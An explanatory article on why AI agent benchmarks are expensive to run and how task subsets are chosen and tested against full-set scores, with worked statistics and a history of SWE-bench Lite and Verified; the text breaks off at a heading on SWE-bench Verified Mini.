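# Running only part of an agent benchmark: how subsets are chosen and how well their scores track the full set

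## Why running an agent benchmark costs so much

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of problems, called tasks, that developers use to measure and compare agents. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that manages the model's tools, memory, retries after errors and order of steps. Each task has a starting state and a grader, a procedure that checks whether the agent succeeded. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 coding tasks. Each task starts with a copy of a real software project and an open problem report from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the grader runs tests on the code the agent changed. An attempt is one agent trying one task once, and a run is one agent's pass through all its assigned tasks. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes, or its average credit per task on benchmarks that give partial credit.

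Running an agent benchmark can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, so developers often run only a subset of the tasks and use that score to estimate the score on the full set. What the money is spent on determines how large a subset they can afford and how much they save by cutting tasks.

Older benchmarks for language models consist mostly of questions that the model answers in a single inference, and the grader compares each answer with a key. The number of inferences in an agent task varies. The model reads the instruction and requests an action, such as opening a file. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, and the model requests another. This repeats until the agent stops or reaches a limit on steps or time.

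### How the tokens add up

Model providers bill by the token, a piece of text about four characters long, and charge less for input tokens, which the model reads, than for output tokens, which it writes. The model keeps nothing between calls, so at every step the scaffold sends the whole history again. Suppose an attempt takes 40 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens of instructions, model output and tool results. The opening call then contains 2,000 tokens, the next one 4,000, and the last one 80,000. Together they come to

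2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,000 × 820 = 1,640,000 input tokens,

or 820 times the input of one question with a 2,000-token prompt. For *n* steps that each add *a* tokens, the total is *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input. At 80 steps it reaches 6.48 million tokens.

Measurements on real agents show gaps of the same order. Bai, Huang and colleagues (*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, 2026) ran eight models in the OpenHands scaffold on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with four attempts per task. On average, a task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round code-reasoning question and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-round chat about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference.

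Prompt caching removes much of this cost. *Silent and Costly* (2026) explains that when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses its earlier computation and charges less for the repeated part. Agents benefit because each prompt is normally the previous one with text added at the end. Anthropic's *Pricing*, for example, lists storing new text in the cache for five minutes at 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back at a tenth of the normal price on most models.

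Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5. At those prices, the input of the 40-step attempt costs $3.28 without caching. With caching, storing each of the 80,000 distinct tokens once costs $0.20, at $2.50 per million, and the remaining 1.56 million tokens are cache reads that cost $0.31, at $0.20 per million. This cuts the input cost by 84%, to $0.51. If the model itself wrote 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, output adds $0.20 in either case, and the attempt costs $0.71 with caching instead of $3.48 without it. A single question with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer costs $0.009, so the agent task costs about 80 times as much even when caching works perfectly. The saving can be larger on models with steeper cache discounts. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens but only $0.25 per million for cache reads,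 so caching would cut the cost of the same input from $16.40 to $1.39.

In practice caching is less reliable than this. A scaffold that puts the current time near the top of its instructions breaks the match, and everything after that point is charged at full price. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested caching with four models on DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of research questions that agents answer by searching the web. Caching cut the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Most of the saving came from a fixed block of instructions 10,000 tokens long, so the percentages may not apply to an agent with short instructions and a long history. Cached tokens can also remain a large expense. When Bai and colleagues broke down the bills for Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest item in every phase of the work, despite their low price, because the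 agent read so many cached tokens.

### What else multiplies the bill

The token bill covers only the model. Each attempt also needs its own environment, often a virtual machine with the right software and files. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built a system that spreads attempts over hundreds of virtual machines, because running a single benchmark one task at a time could take weeks. Grading adds to the cost when a program cannot check the result. On CUA-World, a benchmark of long tasks in specialist software, a second language model grades a record of each attempt against a checklist. Benchmarks such as MLE-bench and PaperBench, on which agents do machine-learning work, also need graphics processors.

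Measuring how dependable an agent is requires running each task several times, and eight attempts per task cost about eight times as much as one. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a case from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which performance fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when measured by consistency over eight. The cost of each attempt also varies, because the same agent can take different routes through the same task. In the SWE-bench Verified data of Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four attempts typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a narrower spread, 1.34-fold, across repeated runs of identical task descriptions from the same benchmark.

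Raising a model's reasoning effort, a setting that governs how much it thinks before it acts, makes a run more expensive but does not always improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark they tested. The benefit also depends on the tasks. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models as agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, though medium cost twice as much. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, moving from low to medium effort raised its score from 35.3% to 59.9% and its cost by 55%. A developer who does not know in advance whether more effort will help has to pay for runs at several settings to find out.

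The scaffold also affects cost. Hugging Face reports a 33-fold spread in cost between agent configurations on identical tasks, based on a $22,000 sweep with Exgentic, an open framework for testing agents. A configuration is a model plus a scaffold, so differences in model prices probably account for part of that spread. Four of the five best configurations in *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, which publishes results from the same framework, use Claude Opus 4.5, and their average cost ranges from $3.78 to $8.54 per task. With the model fixed, the scaffold alone changes the cost by a factor of 2.3, though this comparison covers only agents good enough to reach the top five.

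Failed attempts also add to the expense, costing 20% to 54% more than successful ones on *The Open Agent Leaderboard*. Bai and colleagues compared the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that all eight of their models failed with the 230 that all eight solved. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved tasks. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues attribute this to models lacking a reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop, so they keep searching and rereading. Some of the gap may also exist because hard tasks are longer. Either way, a benchmark hard enough to separate the best agents tends to cost more per task than one that most of them pass.

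### What developers have paid

The most complete public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project that ran many agents under common conditions and recorded their costs. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 per attempt. This covered only one run of each configuration, with at most two scaffolds per benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) later put the total cost of 242 runs from the leaderboard at about $46,000.

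Averages don't show most of the variation in cost. The table below lists the medians that Ndzomga calculated and the lowest and highest costs that Hugging Face took from the live leaderboard in April 2026.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Tasks | Cheapest run | Median run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer questions that need web search and reasoning | 165 | $7.80 | $140 | $2,829 |
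| Online Mind2Web | Carry out tasks on live websites | 300 | $5 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix problems in software projects | 50 | $4 | $163 | $1,600 |
| SciCode | Program scientific algorithms | 65 | $0.12 | $67 | $625 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce the results of research papers | 45 | $2 | $66 | $510 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests | 50 | $0.31 | $22 | $180 |

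The cost of a run depends more on the model's price than on the number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified Mini has a sixth as many tasks as Online Mind2Web, but its most expensive run cost almost the same. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. They left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated that the evaluations would cost about $20,000.

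More expensive runs did not reliably score higher. The GAIA run at the top of the price range used OpenAI's o3 with the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold and scored 28.5%. Its price does not account for caching. Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard's website, lists the same scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.5% for $178.

Most of these prices are for 2025 models. The leaderboard has since grown to 26,597 attempts, but its team has stopped adding new models so it can work on measuring reliability. Aggarwal and colleagues give the cost per task for 2026 models on four computer-use benchmarks.

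| Benchmark | Kind of task | Agents | Model cost per task | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Everyday desktop tasks | 54 configurations of many models | $0.01 to $1.71 | 33.6% to 91.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long desktop tasks | 19 configurations of many models | $0.39 to $10.01 | 1.5% to 76.9% |
| MyPCBench | Tasks on a user's personal computer | GPT-6 Astra at four effort settings | $4.33 to $4.81 | 88.3% to 93.6% |
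| CUA-World | Long tasks in specialist software | GPT-6 Astra at four effort settings | $8.42 to $15.06 | 86.7% to 94.2% |

These figures leave out the cost of hosting the virtual machines and any separate calls to a grading model. They also come from subsets of each benchmark. If the remaining tasks cost about as much each as those that Aggarwal and colleagues ran, one run of all 143 CUA-World tasks with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $1,200 to $2,150.

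High scores on OSWorld have become cheap, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort reaching 91.6% for $0.11 per task. But the move to longer tasks has pushed costs back up. Claude Opus 5 at low effort issued about 14 batches of actions per task on OSWorld, at a cost of $0.39. On OSWorld 2.0 it issued about 147 batches per task, at a cost of $10.01, so about ten times as many steps cost 26 times as much. Based on the token arithmetic, cost should grow faster than the number of steps, and caching reduced this effect here but did not remove it.

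### Why earlier ways of shrinking a benchmark carry over badly

Cost was already a problem for single-inference benchmarks. Running 30 models on HELM, a collection of 42 test scenarios that Stanford University released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 in fees and computing, according to Hugging Face. Perlitz and colleagues then showed that 100 to 200 times less computing ranked the models in nearly the same order. They developed a procedure that tests every model with a small amount of computing and uses more only for the leading ones.

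Other researchers selected individual questions. tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions, to 100, and estimated scores on the whole exam to within about 2%. It used item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that predicts whether a test-taker will answer a question correctly from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Anchor Points could rank 87 combinations of model and prompt on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, using only 1 to 30 examples.

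The benchmarks could be cut heavily because they held thousands of questions, many of which separated the models in much the same way. Researchers could use earlier models' answers to choose a few questions that represented the rest.

Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to cut. The seven that Ndzomga studied from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have between 45 and 307 tasks. A benchmark of 50 tasks can't be cut a hundredfold, and even a tenfold cut would leave only five tasks, so a single lucky pass would raise the score by 20 percentage points.

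Published results are also scarce, because each one costs so much to produce. Those seven benchmarks had results for only 13 to 38 agents each. Online Mind2Web, for example, has 300 tasks but had results for only 22 agents. With so many possible subsets, many will reproduce those 22 agents' scores by coincidence, and a selection method can easily pick one that gives the wrong score for the next agent. The results are noisy as well, because most of the agents had attempted each task only once. A task that an agent passes half the time is therefore recorded as simply a pass or a failure.

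A subset chosen from the results of some agents has to work for later agents whose scaffolds handle tools, memory and retries differently, even when the model is familiar. Tasks that separated the earlier agents well may not separate the later ones. Single-inference benchmarks hardly had this problem. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, 51 agents joined the original 50 within three and a half months, bringing 17 types of scaffold that the original group did not include.

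Hugging Face concluded in April 2026 that agent benchmarks can be made only 2 to 3.5 times smaller while preserving the ranking of agents, compared with 100 to 200 times for single-inference benchmarks. The estimate comes from Ndzomga's rule of keeping only tasks of medium difficulty, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making the benchmarks 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. This is weak evidence that agent benchmarks can't shrink further, because Ndzomga chose the rule to remove about half the tasks. The estimate also counts tasks, and a subset that keeps the longer ones saves less money than its size suggests. Later in 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues used a different selection method to cut OSWorld almost sixfold, from 295 tasks to 50. By the same standard, they had to keep 52 of the 63 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where each task costs far more.

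## How to tell whether a subset tracks the full set

The error in a subset score comes entirely from the tasks left out. Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks and a developer runs *n* of them. The full-set score is a weighted average of the score on the subset and the score on the left-out tasks, with weights *n*/*N* and 1 − *n*/*N*. Subtracting it from the subset score gives

subset score − full-set score = (1 − *n*/*N*) × (subset score − score on the left-out tasks).

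A subset score is misleading only if the agent scores higher or lower on the subset than on the tasks left out. The error is the difference between those two scores multiplied by the share of tasks left out. Since the two scores can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, the error can't exceed the share of tasks left out.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it runs the coding benchmark of that name on 484 of its 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Leaving out these 3.2% of the tasks can shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if an agent passes all 484 tasks and none of the 16, or the reverse. The shift is normally much smaller. GPT-5 Mini, for example, scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. Model developers have made similar cuts. OpenAI's GPT-5 result covers 477 tasks, which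 limits the shift to 4.6 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet result covers 489, which limits it to 2.2 points.

A small subset's score alone barely narrows the possible full-set score. If an agent passes 60% of a 50-task subset from a 500-task benchmark, its full-set score could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on the other 450 tasks. To narrow that range, we need a reason to expect the left-out tasks to resemble those in the subset, such as having chosen the subset at random.

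### How far off a random subset is likely to be

The standard error is the typical size of the error over all the random subsets a developer might draw. For an agent whose full-set score is *p*, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)).

The left-hand factor is the usual standard error formula for an opinion poll. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every benchmark score. The right-hand factor is the finite-population correction, which shrinks as the subset includes more of the benchmark and reaches zero when it includes every task.

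If an agent scores 60% on all 500 tasks and a random 50 are run, the poll formula gives a standard error of √(0.24/50), or 6.9 points. The correction multiplies this by 0.95, which lowers it to about 6.6 points. The agent will score between 53% and 67% on roughly two-thirds of random subsets, and its score will be off by more than 13 points on about one in 20.

Whether to use the correction depends on what the score is meant to estimate. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) distinguishes performance on a fixed set of problems from performance on the wider population of tasks they represent. Miller's formulas are for the wider population. For that purpose, even the full 500 tasks are a sample, with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the correction does not apply. A developer who only wants to estimate the full-benchmark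 score should use the correction.

The formula also assumes that the developer draws tasks one by one from the whole benchmark. Taking many tasks from a few software projects is riskier, because an agent that does well on one task from a project tends to do well on the others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) gives a correction that multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (*V* − 1)*r*), where *V* is the number of tasks from each source and *r* is the correlation between results within a source. With ten tasks from each of five projects and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by 38%.

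#### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Developers often want to know which of two agents is better, and they can use a subset to determine this more reliably than to estimate either agent's full-set score. If both agents run the same tasks, an unusually easy subset raises both scores, so much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, uses the paired difference on each task, which is 1 if only agent A passes, −1 if only agent B passes, and 0 if they get the same result. The average of these differences is the gap between the two scores.

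Suppose A scores 60% and B scores 56% on 500 tasks, and they disagree on 12% of them. A must then be the only one to pass 8% of the tasks, and B the only one to pass 4%. The variance of the paired difference is 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.1184, so for 50 tasks the standard error of the gap is

√(0.1184/50) × 0.95 = 4.6 points.

The true gap of 4 points is 0.87 standard errors above zero. Under a normal approximation, the agents come out in the right order about 81% of the time, with half of all ties counted as correct. By exact count, A is ahead in 74% of random subsets, tied in 12% and behind in 14%.

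Running the agents on separate random subsets gives up the advantage of pairing. The table uses the same two agents and the same approximation.

| Tasks run, out of 500 | Standard error of A's score | Right order, same tasks | Right order, separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 points | 81% | 67% |
| 100 | 4.4 points | 90% | 74% |
| 250 | 2.2 points | 99.5% | 90% |

The benefit depends on how often the two agents get different results on the same task. Two versions of one agent may differ on only a few tasks, while two unrelated agents with the same 4-point gap may differ on a third of them, so comparing them would take a much larger subset.

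### Measuring agreement

A developer with full results for several agents can check a subset by calculating each agent's score on it from those results. This invented example has five agents and two possible subsets of 50 tasks each.

| Agent | Full set | Subset X | Subset Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 52% | 70% |
| B | 62% | 44% | 60% |
| C | 58% | 38% | 56% |
| D | 55% | 34% | 58% |
| E | 40% | 16% | 42% |

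The **score error** is the mean absolute difference between the estimated and true full-set scores, in percentage points. If each estimate is just the subset score, the score error is 20.2 points for X and 1.8 for Y.

**R-squared** compares the estimates with a simple alternative, which is to guess the average full-set score for every agent. Its formula is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors)/(sum of squared differences between the full-set scores and their mean).

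The mean here is 57%, and the squared differences from it add up to 488. The squared errors for Y add up to 21, so its R-squared is 0.96. For X they add up to 2,065, which gives an R-squared of −3.2 and means that X's predictions are far worse than guessing 57% every time.

**Spearman's rho** correlates the agents' ranks rather than their scores. With no ties among *m* agents, it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences)/(*m*(*m*² − 1)). Subset X keeps all five agents in order, so its rho is 1. Subset Y swaps C and D, so its rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

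**Kendall's tau** is the number of pairs of agents in the same order on both lists, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five agents make ten pairs, and Y reverses one of them, so its tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. Ndzomga notes that (tau + 1)/2 is the chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the right order, here 90%. Tau is usually lower than rho for the same lists, so one study's tau can't be compared directly with another's rho.

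Subset X ranks all five agents correctly but gets every score badly wrong, because its tasks are harder than average for all of them. Rank correlations can't detect this because, as *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) points out, they don't change as long as the scores stay in the same order. The paper therefore recommends reporting a measure of error as well. *EvalBuilder* (2026) adds a spread ratio, the standard deviation of the agents' scores on the small benchmark divided by that on the reference benchmark. The ratio for X is 1.22, so X exaggerates the differences between agents by about a fifth.

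Errors like those of X are common because agents tend to pass and fail the same tasks. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "common shift" for the part of the error that all the models share. In the earlier example of a random 50 of 500 tasks, each agent's score has a standard error of 6.6 points. If the agents' results have an average correlation of 0.5, the common shift is typically about 4.9 points for a group of ten agents, and it stays above 4.6 points however many agents are added. Most random subsets have a small common shift, but a few have a large one and give wrong scores for every agent at once.

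A developer can sometimes correct a subset's scores. Multiplying each score on X by 0.82 and adding 26.8 points reproduces all five full-set scores to within one point. The developer must already have full-set results to fit this line, and the correction helps with a new agent only if the same line holds for that agent.

### How a comparison can flatter a subset

#### The subset is part of the full set

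A subset's score will agree to some extent with the full-set score simply because the full set includes the subset's tasks. *Subscale/total correlations* (2021) explains that part of a psychological questionnaire will correlate with the total even if the answers to different questions are unrelated. If every agent passed or failed each task by a coin toss, the expected correlation between scores on *n* tasks and scores on the full set of *N* would be about √(*n*/*N*). This would be 0.32 for 50 of 500 tasks and 0.71 for 250 of 500, even though subset scores would not help predict scores on the other tasks.

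Measurement error shared by the short and full forms of a test artificially raises the correlation between them, and psychologists have long corrected for this when they shorten tests. Angoff (1954), in *The Estimation of Nonspurious Correlations*, estimated the correlation between the full test and a similar subtest that was not part of it. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* applies a related correction to intelligence tests.

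With task-level results, a developer can compare the subset's score with the score on the left-out tasks. The identity at the start of the section converts the subset's error against the full set into its error against the left-out tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues needed 52 of the 63 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 for their subset. If a subset of that size misses the full-set score by 1 point, it misses the score on the other 11 tasks by 5.7 points. The overlap between the subset and the full set is harmless if the only aim is to reproduce the full-set score, since the developer has run those 52 tasks, but a close match to that score does not show that they represent the other 11.

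#### Widely spread agents are easy to rank

A rank correlation can be high because the group contains very strong and very weak agents, which almost any subset would rank correctly. In the invented table, dropping the best and worst agents leaves B, C and D. Subset Y now has one of three pairs in the wrong order, and its tau falls from 0.80 to 0.33. R-squared also falls, from 0.96 to 0.31, because the remaining scores are close to their mean. The score error rises only from 1.8 to 2.3 points. *Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (2024) found that Kendall's tau between whole benchmarks also depended on whether the comparison covered the top 5, 10 or 15 models.

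Reporting results separately for close and distant pairs solves this problem. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) group pairs of models by the gap between their full-set scores and calculate how often the subset ranks the pairs in each group correctly. They then find the smallest gap at which the subset is right at least 80% of the time. By that standard, 50 tasks are too few to distinguish the two agents 4 points apart, because the better one scores strictly higher only 74% of the time.

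Scoring many random subsets of the same size on the same agents also helps. Random subsets benefit just as much from the overlap and the wide spread, so a chosen subset has to track the full set more closely than they do to show that its selection method helps.

#### The same agents chose and tested the subset

There are more than 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 50 tasks from 500, so the subset that best reproduces 20 agents' scores will do so partly by luck. Testing it on the same 20 agents therefore overstates how accurate it will be for other agents. The solution is to divide the agents into calibration agents, whose results help choose the subset, and held-out agents, whose results are used only to test it.

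When there are too few agents to set many aside, leave-one-agent-out testing makes better use of their results. The developer removes one agent, chooses a subset using the other agents' results, fits any formula for estimating scores, and predicts the removed agent's full-set score. Repeating this for every agent gives a prediction to compare with each true score. The developer has to choose the subset again each time, not just refit the formula, because otherwise the removed agent's results will have influenced the choice.

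Since each round can select different tasks, this procedure tests the selection method rather than one particular subset. It can also be too easy, because a removed agent may closely resemble some that remain, such as the same model with a slightly different scaffold. Ndzomga therefore also removed all agents with the same scaffold together, and in a separate test used only earlier agents to predict later ones. This last test is closest to what a developer faces, because new agents are often stronger than any in the calibration group. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested 11 prediction methods on 19 language-model benchmarks and found that they became much less accurate for models stronger than those that supplied the data.

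*EvalBuilder* reports results for pairs of familiar models separately from results for pairs with at least one held-out model. A developer comparing a new agent with an old one needs the second set of results.

#### Both scores come from one run

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and setting it to zero did not remove the variation.

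Most comparisons take the subset score and the full-set score from the same run, so a lucky pass on a subset task raises both. This makes subsets look more accurate than they are, especially large ones. Suppose an agent averages 60% on 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The score on a random 450 of those tasks has a standard error of only 0.7 points when compared with the full-set score from the same run, but 1.7 points when compared with the agent's average over many runs. For 50 tasks, the two figures are nearly equal, at 6.6 and 6.7 points, because the choice of tasks and the luck on those tasks matter more than the luck the two scores share.

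A fairer test takes the subset score from one run and the full-set score from another, or from the average of several. This requires no new runs if the benchmark publishes repeated attempts. *DeltaSelect* (2026), which compares versions of coding agents, estimates variation between runs by repeatedly picking one of the four published outcomes for each task.

Repeating attempts at the same tasks is a less efficient way to improve the subset score itself than adding tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from the choice of questions and noise in a model's answers, and more attempts reduce only the noise in the answers. In Miller's example, where the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, making four attempts per task instead of one halves the variance of the score. Running four times as many tasks once each would cut the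 variance to a quarter of its original value for about the same money.

### Tools for choosing tasks and estimating scores

#### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the tasks into groups, such as domains, repositories or difficulty levels, and draws at random from each. If an agent passes 90% of the tasks in one half of a benchmark and 30% in the other, drawing 25 tasks from each half reduces the standard error of a 50-task subset's score from 6.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The groups can be based on earlier agents' results or on the tasks themselves. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate how much each question requires each of 16 abilities and kinds of knowledge, so selection can begin before any model has run the benchmark.

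The usual rule is to take tasks from each group in proportion to its size. Huang uses this rule to test coverage, which is how well a subset represents the kinds of task in the full set. The subset must include at least each group's proportional share, rounded down, and at least one task from every group. For example, a 50-task subset of a 500-task benchmark would need at least three tasks from a repository that has 34. Neyman allocation instead takes more tasks from groups whose results vary more, which reduces the error further but requires earlier runs to estimate the variation.

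#### Greedy selection

There are more than 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 50 tasks from 500, too many for any computer to check, so greedy selection builds the subset one task at a time. At each step it tries every remaining task and keeps the one that most improves the chosen measure, such as R-squared. This takes 23,775 trials in total. The method never removes a task once it is chosen, and with few calibration agents it can easily pick tasks that match those agents' full-set scores by chance.

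In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) select tasks whose results are informative about the full-set score but do not duplicate those of tasks already in the subset.

#### Ridge regression

Ridge regression estimates the full-set score by giving each task in the subset its own weight. If *x*ᵢ is an agent's result on task *i*, the estimate is *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. The method chooses the weights that minimise

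(sum of squared errors over the calibration agents) + λ × (sum of squared task weights).

With 20 agents and 50 tasks, ordinary regression can usually fit the known scores perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which would predict a new agent's score badly. The penalty λ keeps the weights small, so no single task counts for too much. Ridge regression can also correct for a subset that is too hard or too easy, as the straight line did for subset X. It can be more useful than selecting tasks carefully. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, a random sample with a regression did better than most of the specialised methods.

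#### Item response theory

Item response theory, which tinyBenchmarks used, puts agents and tasks on a single scale. In its one-parameter form, an agent with ability θ passes a task of difficulty *b* with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. An agent one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and one two units above passes 88%. A developer fits the difficulties to earlier agents' results, estimates a new agent's ability from the subset, and uses the formula to predict that agent's results on the tasks it did not run. This method accounts for a subset being harder or easier than the full set. The two-parameter form adds a number for each task that sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability.

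The model also shows which tasks are worth running. One attempt at a task gives *p*(1 − *p*) of information about an agent's ability, where *p* is that agent's chance of passing. This peaks at 0.25 when the chance is 50% and is 0.21 at 30% or 70%. At 90% it falls to 0.09, so a developer would need almost three such tasks to learn as much as from one with even odds. But a developer choosing tasks in advance doesn't know *p* for a new agent, only the task pass rate, which is the share of earlier agents or attempts that passed. A much stronger agent might pass 95% of the time on a task that half of the earlier agents passed, and the task would then give less than a fifth of the maximum information about that agent.

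## SWE-bench Lite, Verified and Verified Mini: subsets curated by hand

The standard error formulas are for tasks drawn at random, so they don't apply to three widely used subsets of SWE-bench, whose makers chose tasks for their properties. The full benchmark has 2,294 coding tasks. SWE-bench Lite keeps 300 of them to cut the cost of a run, and SWE-bench Verified keeps 500 that human reviewers judged sound. SWE-bench Verified Mini keeps 50 of the Verified tasks, so it costs less to run and needs far less storage.

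### From a GitHub issue to a graded task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. They collected about 93,000 from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 accepted ones that resolved an issue (usually a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and discarded candidates that would not install or in which no test went from failing to passing.

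The agent sees the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grader runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, plus tests that passed before it and should still pass. The agent passes the task only if every test passes. The median task has one test of the fix and 51 that check that existing behavior still works, so a single test often decides the result. If that test checks for something that isn't in the issue, even a correct fix will fail.

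Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks (37%), while Flask, the smallest contributor, supplies 11.

### Lite: smaller and more self-contained

Early systems scored so low on SWE-bench that Jimenez and colleagues worried the benchmark would discourage developers. The best model in their original tests, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. They created SWE-bench Lite to be cheaper to run and more approachable.

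SWE-bench's makers chose the tasks in SWE-bench Lite using fixed rules, which they list on the SWE-bench website. The rules exclude issues that have fewer than 40 words or that contain images, outside links, or references to other issues, pull requests or specific versions of the code. They also exclude tasks whose original fix edits more than one file, has more than three separate blocks of changes, or creates or removes a file. Tasks with tests that check error messages are excluded as well. The makers then sampled 300 of the remaining tasks.

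According to the website, Lite preserves the distribution and range of difficulty of the full benchmark while concentrating on self-contained bug fixes. It covers 11 of the 12 projects, but the two aims conflict because Lite excludes fixes that edit more than one file, and the average fix in the full benchmark edits 1.7 files and 33 lines. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), developers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, compared with fewer than 10% of Lite's.

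Lite was useful for comparing many versions of one agent, because testing each version took about an eighth as many attempts as on the full set. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran their main test on all 2,294 tasks and tried out changes to their scaffold on Lite. For example, showing the model a whole file instead of 100 lines at a time lowered its Lite score from 18.0% to 12.7%.

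### Verified: three reviewers for every task

OpenAI built Verified because it suspected that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. It worked with the SWE-bench team and hired 93 developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. If any of them gave a 2 or a 3, or reported another major problem, OpenAI dropped the task. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 539. OpenAI then kept as many of the tasks estimated to take over an hour as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

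Sampling therefore removed only about 40 tasks, while the review removed more than 1,100. The aim was to keep tasks that a capable agent could be expected to solve, even if the score no longer matched the original benchmark. Cost was not a selection criterion.

All 12 projects remain, but Django's share rises to 46% (231 tasks according to *SWE-Proof*, 2026). The developers estimated, roughly, that 196 of the 500 tasks would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. In a small check by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from the under-15-minute group (cited in Brand and Denain, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025).

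Verified and Lite are separate selections from the same benchmark, and most of their tasks differ. Lee, Jung and Nam (2026) found in *DARE* that 207 of Lite's 300 tasks are not in Verified, which leaves 93 in both. Two unrelated selections of these sizes would share about 65, so Lite's tasks were somewhat more likely than average to end up in Verified, as one would expect of self-contained problems.

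Developers gradually moved to Verified. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) counted 41 entries on each leaderboard in mid-November 2024. By July 2025, there were 79 on Lite and 99 on Verified. The median score was 31.5% on Lite and 46.9% on Verified, but different agents entered each leaderboard, so the gap does not measure how much easier Verified is.

### Verified Mini: two projects out of twelve

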